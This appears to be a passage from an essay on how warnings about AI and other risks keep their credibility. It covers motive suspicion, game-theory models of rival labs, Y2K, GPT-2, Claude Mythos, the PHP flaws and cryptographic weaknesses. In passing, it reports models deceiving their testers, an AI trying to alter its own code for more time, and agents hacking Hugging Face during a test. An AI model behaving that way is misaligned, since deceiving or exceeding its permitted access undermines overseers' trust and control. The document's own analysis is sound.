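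Some critics replied by pointing to past errors. The title of Queen's (2026) article on the conservative site PJ Media, *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All*, continues "Just Like Everything Else Was Supposed To". Hendershott's examples include pandemic messaging and rising seas. She says Al Gore once predicted that the sea would swallow her oceanfront house, which is more than a century old and still dry. One house is a very small sample, and she also mentions that her flood insurance premiums have risen sharply.

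Other critics suspected that AI companies benefit from these warnings. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. He argues that investors will pay most for the most powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. Jones calls such warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that works as promotion. When a company asks for regulation, Jones suspects it of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

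David Strom of the conservative site HotAir voiced the most elaborate suspicions. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) mainly complains that frightened people accept controls they would otherwise refuse. His title suggests a list of past false alarms, though programmers fixed the millennium bug and Covid-19 killed millions of people. He believes that someone planned the AI panic and staged the incidents behind it, but admits that "there is no direct proof". In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, published the same day, Strom (2026) describes the warnings as an attempt to create an industry cartel that would be too big to fail.

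Strom also makes a third kind of objection, about evidence. Shortly before Coxon resigned, an incident involving a swarm of AI agents and the AI company Hugging Face caused alarm. Strom says the AI did what it was told in a defective test environment and did not go rogue. Investigators could check that claim against the test records, whatever they thought of Strom's motives or OpenAI's.

### Why a suspected motive does more damage than a mistake

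Under Bayes' rule, a warning is weaker evidence when the people giving it have a record of honest mistakes, but it can be worthless as evidence when they have a motive to warn regardless of the facts.

Suppose a listener puts the chance of some AI danger at 10 per cent, and an expert then warns about it.

| What the listener thinks of the expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after the warning |
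|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Often mistaken | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| As likely to be selling as to be reliable | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Certainly selling | 100% | 100% | 10% |

In this example, a warning from an expert who is often mistaken still raises the listener's estimate of the risk from 10 to 18 per cent. The estimate does not change if the expert would give the same warning whatever the facts. Even a 50 per cent suspicion that the expert is selling something weakens the warning more than a doubled rate of false alarms does.

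Hearing a warning from more experts helps only against the worry that they are mistaken. If five experts who are often mistaken reach their views independently and all warn, the listener should put the danger at about 78 per cent. If the listener is certain that all five are warning because they have something to sell, the figure stays at 10 per cent. This may be why a long list of signatories impresses some readers so much and others so little.

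However, even in the bottom row belief falls back only to 10 per cent, where it started. Learning that a warning is advertising removes a reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is unreal. Serazio accepts this. He thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and that the risks may still be real. Strom worries less about rogue machines than about other dangers, including political control of what AI systems tell people. Jones calls the existential threat "very real", citing bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and complains that exaggeration distracts from it.

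The rule also applies to people who say AI is safe. A company with a product to sell would probably offer reassurance whether or not the product was dangerous, so its reassurance is weak evidence too. When Anthropic restricted access to a model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", but he runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

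### How well the sales-pitch theory fits

The theory explains some warnings better than others. Executives who are about to sell shares gain if investors think their product is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio's argument doesn't depend on them lying, because he says the warnings are part of the pitch "intentional or not". But an unintended benefit is a weaker reason to doubt a warning. Doctors earn money from treating illness, and patients still take a diagnosis seriously unless they think the fee has influenced it.

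The theory that AI warnings are a sales pitch is harder to reconcile with the history, because I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when nobody had such a product to sell. Public opinion also counts against the theory. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, and the Quinnipiac poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Warnings that lead nearly nine in ten people to support independent safety standards are a risky way to raise money.

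Jones's and Strom's suspicion about regulation partly answers this, since costly rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. The suspicion makes sense for licences and paperwork, which rich companies can afford, but much less sense for a halt to developing the most advanced systems, because the rich companies are the ones building them.

Public distrust of AI companies doesn't necessarily reduce fear of AI either. Someone who thinks an executive is dishonest may dismiss his warning as a sales pitch, or may fear his product more because a dishonest person controls it. Most Americans now distrust the leaders of AI companies, and most worry about the technology, so the second reaction seems common, although Quinnipiac's published totals don't show how many people hold both views.

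Suspicion about the motives behind AI warnings has not so far reduced concern, even among conservatives, where it is strongest. Hendershott, Queen and Strom write mainly for conservative readers, and Hendershott notes that President Trump dismissed the warnings as part of a scam. Yet conservatives were about as worried in September 2026 as in 2023. Such commentary may have kept their concern from rising as liberals' did, but other differences between the two groups could explain the gap.

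### A model of warnings between rival laboratories

Companies also suspect one another's motives. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when one laboratory warns another. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system, such as a set of tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities before they cause harm. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

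The first result is a trap in which labs set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action, because they fear losing their place in the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety project costs a lab 10 and prevents a loss of 100. Under the cost-loss rule, the lab should act when the risk is above 10 per cent. But if acting alone also puts the lab behind its rival, which costs it another 40, its threshold rises to 50 per cent. When both labs see a 30 per cent risk, each would gain if they acted together, but neither will act alone.

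The technical name for this is a hysteresis trap. In physics, hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Similarly, the labs keep racing after the evidence has changed.

One lab could try to free both labs by persuading its rival that the danger is serious, but the rival knows the warning could be a trick to slow it down. The second result is that a lab makes this suspicion worse if it shows only its most alarming evidence.

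An alarming test result is weaker evidence of danger when the lab has chosen which result to show. Suppose a lab runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of an alarming result on a safe model and a 30 per cent chance on a dangerous one. If the lab names one test in advance and it comes out alarming, that result is six times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If the lab runs all 20 and shows only one alarming result, a rival learns very little. A dangerous model would almost certainly produce at least one alarming result, but a safe model would do so 64 per cent of the time, so the result is only about 1.6 times as likely from a dangerous model.

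The rival has to discount the evidence in this way even if the lab ran only one test, because it can't tell whether there were others. The paper proposes bringing the rival close to verifying the evidence itself, since a rival that can rerun the tests doesn't need to trust the lab. But a lab that lets a competitor examine its model may also teach the competitor how to build one.

Evidence of real harm might not be enough either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI with general human-level ability, and the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that many people expect to make the competitors more cautious. In the model, the competitors see the technology as more dangerous after the disaster, but they keep racing because the winner's prize is as large as before. A competitor that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even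 speed up to win. The race slows only if the disaster leads governments to change the rewards, for example by making companies liable for damage.

### What it costs to give a warning

Listeners who can't check a warning can still consider what the person giving it sacrificed. A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if the person would make it only if they believed the warning. Signing an open letter requires little sacrifice. Coxon's resignation attracted so much attention partly because leaving a well-paid job requires more. Critics who want to dismiss a warning that involved a sacrifice therefore have to find a hidden benefit. Strom does so by suggesting that Coxon may still own shares in OpenAI, though he says nobody can be sure.

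The public appeals that Axios describes are harder to interpret, because an outsider can't tell from the request whether the company is sincere. A company that asks for rules binding all its competitors gives up much less than one that stops alone, so a cynical company would choose to ask. A sincere company caught in the hysteresis trap would also ask, because stopping alone would achieve little.

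Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, identifies another drawback of warnings. A lab that proves its model can do something dangerous also suggests that the model is very capable, and a competitor may speed up to catch up. Companies do respond to news of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it began its effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough by others.

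In Ding's model, everyone accepts a lab's warning as true because the lab can give it only with proof. The proof makes the competitor slightly more cautious, since rushing now looks riskier. But the competitor also has to guess whether the lab is ahead. Labs that are ahead lose most if a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often, and the competitor takes this into account when guessing.

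In an invented case that follows Ding's formulas, 60 per cent of the labs with proof of a hazard are well ahead. A competitor speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the warning lab is ahead. If it does speed up, a leading lab loses 4 and any other lab loses 2. The expense of preparing a warning ranges from 0 to 20, depending on the lab.

| Value of warning to the lab | Leading labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Warnings after which the competitor speeds up |
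|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 6 | 15% | 22.5% | 75% |

The competitor doesn't speed up after every warning, because leading labs would then mostly stay silent and it would waste effort chasing labs that aren't ahead. If a government pays labs to warn, raising the value of a warning from 4 to 6, more labs warn, but the competitor also chases them more often. In both rows, half of the labs that warn are ahead. An official who checked only the number and quality of published warnings would think the policy had succeeded and miss that the race had sped up.

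Ding also shows when a voluntary warning can reassure outsiders. If a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt the lab itself, it will accept the expense and the risk of pursuit only when it expects the warning to prevent more danger than the faster race creates. In the model, such warnings always reduce the risk of an accident. An outside reward, such as a higher share price, removes that guarantee because the lab may be warning for the money. Serazio's suspicion therefore matters even when the hazard is real and proven.

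Making a personal sacrifice to give a warning can reduce suspicion about a person's motives, but it doesn't address the objection that past warnings were wrong. A man who sells his house because he expects a flood shows that he is sincere, but he may still be wrong about the flood.

### Why people hesitate to warn about unlikely dangers

People who warn of a danger also risk their reputations, especially when the danger is unlikely. Lucius Caviola and three colleagues examined this risk in ten studies reported in 2024. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5 per cent chance that an extremely dangerous virus would emerge within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm but would be wasted if no virus came. Half would have to warn under their own names, and the other half could warn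 anonymously. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. The named group was also much more afraid of blame.

The next study separated low probability from high stakes. Some of the 539 American participants imagined a storm with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99 per cent chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same for both. People who had to warn about the unlikely storm were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to do so anonymously. In a Chinese version with 381 participants, people were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whichever storm they imagined.

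The researchers found the same pattern among people whose warnings might matter. They asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine warning the public in a newspaper article about a threat to their municipality's revenue. The policymakers preferred anonymity more when the threat was a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99 per cent chance of losing $1 million, although the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Another 500 participants, all AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, considered two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one unlikely but severe and the other likely but moderate. They expected to worry more about criticism if they warned about the unlikely risk (an average rating of 3.56) than if they warned about the likely one (2.96).

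All these answers concern hypothetical warnings, and the differences are modest. Even under their own names, people in the virus study were on average slightly more willing than unwilling to speak up. But their fear of blame is realistic. Caviola and his colleagues found that people judged a decision to warn as less justified if the danger never materialised, even though the warner had the same information either way. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake.

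These results count against the sales-pitch theory for some warnings. A researcher who expects criticism for raising an unlikely danger has a reason to keep quiet, so speaking up is some evidence of sincerity. In a further study, participants were much more willing to warn if others had already done so, because they would share any blame. The first scientist to sign a warning therefore gives stronger evidence of sincerity than the hundredth, who may be just as sincere but risks less.

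Fear of blame could also distort what the public hears. If people who put the chance of a danger at 5 per cent stay quiet and people who put it at 90 per cent speak, the warnings in the news will be more confident than expert opinion as a whole, and so will damage credibility more if the danger never comes. One of the ten studies suggests a partial solution. People blamed a warner less for a danger that never came, and trusted the warner more, if the original warning had said how unlikely the danger was.

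## Keeping warnings credible when no harm is seen

People may blame someone for warning of a harm that never happened, even if it was prevented because somebody acted. Emergency planners call this the preparedness paradox. If a town spends a million pounds on a flood wall and the streets stay dry when the river next rises, residents can see what the wall cost but not the flood it prevented.

The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found a similar pattern in American elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage.

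Anyone who says that a warning averted harm has to estimate how much harm would have happened without it. If no harm followed, that estimate could be zero or enormous.

### The millennium bug

For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. To find the age of someone born in 1960, a program running in 1999 subtracted 60 from 99 and got 39. In 2000 it would subtract 60 from 00 and get −60. It might then stop, reject the record or carry on with a wrong answer.

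Companies could widen every stored year to four digits, which was thorough but slow. Or they could add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and anything higher meant the 1900s. The rule was cheaper but only postponed the problem, and some programs with such a rule failed in January 2020. Engineers also set clocks forward on test machines to see what broke.

Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs ran from $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion, or roughly $360 a person. Russian officers also joined American officers in Colorado so that a computer fault would not be mistaken for a missile attack.

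Some systems still failed where repairs had missed the bug, which shows what it could do. About 10,000 British card machines stopped working in the last days of 1999 because they looked a few days ahead, to dates in 2000. The Pentagon could not process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong and so miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 of them.

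Critics of Y2K spending point out that Italy and Russia started late and spent little, yet their banks, telephones and power stations kept working. The economist John Quiggin added that many small businesses and schools in rich countries had also done little and come to no great harm. He argued that waiting to fix whatever broke would have been cheaper for systems on which no lives depended.

Defenders reply that the countries that spent little benefited from other people's work, because they used the same operating systems and banking software as everyone else, which the suppliers had already fixed. Late starters also knew which devices were safe to ignore. Russia used computers to run less of its infrastructure, though that explanation doesn't fit Italy. An office that corrected a few wrong invoices by hand in January 2000 also had no reason to report them.

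There is a good case that Y2K repairs prevented harm at banks, insurers and benefit offices, whose programs constantly calculated with dates and gave wrong answers in tests. There is little reason to think the repairs prevented the plane crashes and blackouts that people imagined, because such failures were rare even where people had prepared badly. The money therefore paid partly for real protection and partly for engineers to inspect machines that had nothing wrong with them, and nobody has a reliable figure for the split.

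Many people, apparently including Strom, now remember the episode as a scare. Most programmers had done their work out of sight before the public took an interest. The failed forecasts came mostly from survivalists and excited journalists, but people remember those forecasts better than the governments' calmer ones.

### Luck and resilience

How people describe a near miss affects how careful they are next time. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, asked people to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. Although the manager's decisions were the same in each case, people rated a manager whose mission escaped disaster by luck almost as highly as one whose mission went smoothly, and well above one whose mission failed.

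In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published experiments on how near misses affect later decisions. They define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Participants made decisions about an approaching hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in storm season or deep-water oil drilling. Those who read about an earlier near miss described as a disaster that didn't happen saw less danger and took fewer precautions than those who read about no near miss. When the description made clear that disaster had almost happened, the effect disappeared or reversed. The pattern also held among people with real experience of the hazard.

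Based on the experiments, warners can keep people cautious after a harmless outcome by explaining how close the harm came. But they may be tempted to describe every escape as luck, which would keep people frightened of things that were never dangerous. Before calling an outcome lucky, a warner needs evidence, such as a failed test or a safeguard that held by a small margin.

### GPT-2 and its copy

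In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued a piece of text. It released a small version and held back the largest, saying that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment. Critics often say that OpenAI declared a feeble chatbot too dangerous for the world, but the company was worried about misuse by people and did not predict that GPT-2 would escape control or kill anyone.

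OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. On its own, that result could mean either that the delay had worked or that the danger was small.

In August 2019, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of OpenAI's full GPT-2 model. For more than two months before OpenAI released the original, anyone could have used the copy to flood the internet with fake news, but no flood came. OpenAI's delay therefore probably prevented little harm that autumn, though it may have given researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. Machine-written spam did become common, as OpenAI had warned, but only after much stronger models appeared from late 2022.

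### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was far more serious. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that the model was much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave a few large companies access so that they could repair their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called for urgent action by policymakers.

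Others suspected exaggeration. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Some sceptics also noted that no catastrophe had followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos on several tests.

Outsiders got some access to the model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute judged it a step up from earlier models. But Quinn reports that the institute couldn't determine whether it could attack well-defended systems.

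The fullest review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen tests into one index, and most of them measured the ability to exploit known flaws. The version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others had relied on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

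The claim about finding flaws is harder to settle. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic was providing up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and produced four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

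Neither result shows how much harm the restriction prevented. People can count the repairs, but most flaws never lead to an attack, and nobody knows how many of these flaws criminals would have found. The calm after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence that a general release of Mythos would have been harmless, because Mythos is well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, according to Epoch AI's index.

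### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, officials and security firms warned that attackers might use two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, to take over huge numbers of sites. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's developers couldn't agree on a safe repair, and the work stalled because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take control of a machine.

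AI changed that. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) traces the discovery to a new audit by the security firm Calif under an OpenAI programme, which produced a working attack. PHP's developers spent months quietly arranging repairs with the largest web hosts before publishing the fix on 21 October.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, reports that Japanese banks were among those that disconnected. Attackers made millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, but the next day German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked.

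By late October, two security writers had described the outcome of the same week in almost opposite ways. In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) wrote that the predicted apocalypse hadn't happened, and that caution only partly explained this, because a great many neglected sites had escaped too. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) admitted that he had expected a wave of break-ins. He credited the secret repairs but also wrote, "We got lucky." If Tinsley and her colleagues are right, Hunt's readers will be less careful next time than Whittaker's.

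The numbers support Hunt on one point. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, reports that on 22 October more than 41 million online services were running affected versions and only about 1 million were running a repaired one. The first figure may overstate the exposure, because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its version number. But if attacks had been easy, millions of exposed services should have produced many victims within days. Dozens of experts told Greig that the attack methods in circulation seldom worked outside a laboratory.

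But Hunt's argument doesn't show that the precautions were useless. Secrecy protected the neglected sites as well as the repaired ones, because it kept most attackers from starting earlier. The time gained may also still matter, since an attack that is difficult in October may be routine by spring.

Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one security firm saw at least six successful attacks and another found 24 compromised firewalls, two of them apparently linked to the US government. By the end of October, attackers had broken into specific targets but had not carried out mass break-ins. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

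### Cryptography

Outsiders could at least examine the PHP flaws, but they have to take more on trust with the December 2026 warning about cryptography. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which helps to protect US government communications, said that AI companies' discoveries posed "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. On the same day the agency and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

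The two announcements may be compatible, but few readers would have worked out how from reading them. A spy can copy encrypted files now and read them years later, so a weakness can seriously threaten a government's secrets without putting online shopping at immediate risk.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent.

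If the world switches to the new standards and nobody ever reports a break-in through the old ones, some people will say the warning worked and others will say the companies exaggerated. The lack of reported break-ins will be consistent with both explanations.

There is already some evidence that the weaknesses are real. Both companies are moving up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive response to trivial weaknesses. The Rupture Brief reports that the three federal bodies also said the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use. The National Security Agency has its own cryptographers, who would probably have noticed if the companies had invented the weaknesses. This evidence doesn't show how much harm would follow if everyone else took their time switching.

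### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that early alarms about AI make later ones harder to raise, which they call the "Lemoine effect" on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most easily alarmed person raises a concern first, always too early, and other people rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to make the concern reasonable, society has learned not to take it seriously.

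Yudkowsky and Soares say that the world did nothing in response to events that people used to say would serve as warning signs. Their examples include a Microsoft chatbot that wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models that deceived the researchers testing them, and an AI system that tried to change its own code to get more time for a task.

If 100 people watch for a danger and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of raising a groundless alarm in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A premature alarm is likely whether or not the danger later becomes real, so an alarm that proves wrong is very weak evidence about the danger.

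The second half is a claim about psychology, and some of the history goes against it. Many researchers mocked OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, but large companies and governments took Anthropic's warning about Mythos seriously seven years later. Even the subject of Lemoine's alarm regained some respectability when Anthropic began research in 2025 on the possible welfare of its models. Public fear of extinction from AI also rose again after falling in 2024.

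More plausibly, an early alarm may delay later ones or lead people to demand more evidence, without making it impossible to be heard. A problem can stall in this way without any ridicule, as one did among PHP's developers. They saw a flaw in 2024 and judged that nobody could use it to take over a machine. Serious work resumed only when somebody produced a working attack. If the developers had written down in 2024 what would change their minds, they might have checked again as AI tools improved.

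### Practices that leave a record

Warners can publish such a note before the outcome is known, stating what harm they expect without action, by roughly when, and what they would expect to see if the precaution worked. For the PHP flaws, a security agency might have written that it expected thousands of break-ins among unrepaired sites within a month, and that fewer than a hundred would mean the flaws were harder to exploit than it had feared.

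No one seems to have tested this on public warnings, but medicine offers a close parallel. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit. After that, when researchers had to register their main measure of success in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but it still suggests that people easily find success when they can define it afterwards.

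Publishing an explanation after a false alarm also seems to help. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie advises agencies to explain every false alarm. If people understand why one happened, she writes, their response to the next warning usually won't weaken. The note summarises other research and has no new data, so it supports the practice but doesn't show how large the benefit is.

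Explanations are more credible when they include something embarrassing. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI admitted in a report the following month that it could have reacted sooner. A company writing only to impress investors would probably have left that out. Similarly, after critics accused the podcast host Rob Wiblin of being too alarmist about Mythos, he put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50 per cent. He went through the arguments publicly in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, so his listeners can judge how he handles a challenge as well as whether he was right.

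Outside checks address the suspicion that a warning is self-serving, which the warner's own account cannot do. The argument about Mythos became more precise once people other than Anthropic had results to discuss, and the curl maintainers' disappointing experience was as useful as the institute's tests. Giving outsiders access matters most when the warner gains from being believed, as a company does when it is about to sell shares.

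Outsiders can sometimes check a dangerous cryptographic finding without learning how to use it. In July 2026 Anthropic published two findings that, according to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), affect no system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a complete break is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see that it works. If the break were dangerous, an outsider could instead make up a secret key and ask the company to recover it, which would prove that the company could do so without revealing its method. This wouldn't work for a finding that only shortens an attack from billions of years to millions. Experts would then have to study the argument, and even a computer-checked proof needs a person to confirm that it proves the right thing.

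People who issue warnings can apparently admit uncertainty without losing much trust if they are specific, though they are often reluctant to say "we do not know" for fear of looking weak. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced people's trust in it only slightly, while a vague verbal admission that it might be wrong reduced trust more. On that evidence, "between none and several thousand break-ins, and we can't narrow it further" is better than "it is hard to say". Their experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures, so the result may not apply to harm that never occurred.

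### When "it was averted" becomes an excuse

Someone who counts every quiet outcome as a success for their warning can never be proved wrong. Mackie compares a sound warning to fire insurance, which homeowners don't regret buying when their house doesn't burn down. The comparison is fair for a single warning. But insurers know how many houses burn each year, and customers can check whether the premium is reasonable. Without similar data on how often the predicted harm occurs, the comparison could excuse any warning.

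The most useful test of a warning is what happened to the people who ignored it. Suppose a warner predicts serious trouble at 30 per cent of firms that don't repair a fault, and 9,000 firms repair it while 1,000 don't. If about 300 of the 1,000 get into trouble, the repairs probably prevented trouble at about 2,700 of the others. If only 3 do, the repairs prevented trouble at about 27, and the warner overstated the risk by a factor of a hundred, even though the 9,000 firms that made the repair were unharmed.

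Y2K and the PHP flaws both show why comparisons between repaired and unrepaired firms need careful interpretation. The unrepaired firms may have had simpler computers or benefited from repairs their suppliers made. These explanations are reasonable if someone can check them, for instance by finding out which software an Italian bank was running, but they become excuses if the warner invents a new one after each comparison that doesn't support the warning.

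A long, unbroken run of successes should also raise suspicion, because precautions sometimes fail. If each precaution has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a real danger, the chance of stopping ten out of ten is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). Someone who claims ten averted disasters and no failures has probably counted some dangers that weren't real. The case for the Y2K repairs is more believable because it includes a failure, the Sheffield hospital's mistake.

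Critics can misuse the absence of harm just as easily. Someone who treats every safe outcome as proof that the warning was exaggerated would have called the Y2K repairs a waste even if every bank had needed them.

The comparison test isn't available for a worldwide AI catastrophe, because there is no second world that ignored the warning. If governments halt a project they consider dangerous and everyone survives, only indirect evidence could support the claim that the halt saved them. Investigators might find that the system had tried to disable its safeguards in tests, or that similar systems had caused smaller accidents elsewhere. If they find no such evidence, the people who demanded the halt can still defend it as a sensible precaution given what they knew, but they can't honestly claim that it averted a catastrophe.

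## Keeping warnings credible after a predicted date passes

People may never learn whether a warning averted a disaster, but they can easily tell when a predicted date has passed. Climate campaigners have seen this happen to their forecasts more often than people who warn about AI. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon, they collected 79 forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. The predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and none of those 48 forecasts had come true.

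About 43 per cent of the forecasts did not mention any uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81 per cent of their forecasts, while other forecasters did so in less than half of theirs. But when Rode and Fischbeck counted search results, they found that forecasts with no mention of uncertainty had a larger presence online. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame could explain part of the difference in online presence, since newspapers will repeat a prediction by Prince Charles, one of their examples, however he words it.

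On average, the 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away, and the 68 later ones 21 years away. Different people made these forecasts, so the steady average doesn't show that anyone moved a date. But some people did move theirs. Rode says Prince Charles repeatedly warned of ecosystem collapse and gave a new final date whenever the old one expired.

Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failed predictions like this can undermine trust in climate science. They did not measure trust, so their study is good evidence of how forecasters behave but not of how the public reacts.

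### What the expired AI forecasts predicted

Critics often confuse three kinds of statement about AI. A forecast of ability gives a date by which AI will be able to do something, and a forecast of catastrophe gives a date by which it will do terrible harm. A call for regulation is a request for a government or company to act, and under the cost-loss rule it can be sensible even if the harm is unlikely.

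Nearly all the well-known AI forecasts whose dates have passed were about what AI would be able to do. Herbert Simon's predictions about chess and human work were hopeful forecasts, not warnings. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, was also hopeful. He wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he believed the magazine had misquoted him.

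More recent forecasts of AI's abilities have failed too. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of dated forecasts, marks this "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Another forecaster in the review gave a 60 per cent chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. None did, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these problems.

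The best-known public appeals of 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe. "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published that spring, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A few weeks later, the "Statement on AI Risk" called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. People can disagree with either request, but neither was a forecast that has since failed.

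Around the start of 2025, a writer worried about AI risk looked for failed forecasts of AI catastrophe. The critics who accused AI researchers of crying wolf had not cited any, so the writer asked for examples on Twitter. Nobody produced a specific forecast that had proved false. People instead sent calls for strict rules. In one, a non-profit had proposed heavy safeguards for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although companies had already released models that exceeded that threshold without disaster.

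This search is weak evidence. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and most of the writer's followers already shared the writer's view. The writer also used a strict definition that excluded every proposal for regulation. An organisation that wants to restrict a model must think it might be dangerous, so people may reasonably remember its proposal as an alarm, even if nobody predicted a disaster.

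Few forecasts of AI catastrophe could have failed by then anyway, because most of those with dates are recent. Jacob Coxon's warning concerns the end of this decade, and Evan Hubinger's runs until 2036. The writer also accepted a deadline, conceding that the accusation would be fair if no AI able to overpower humanity had appeared within about ten years.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

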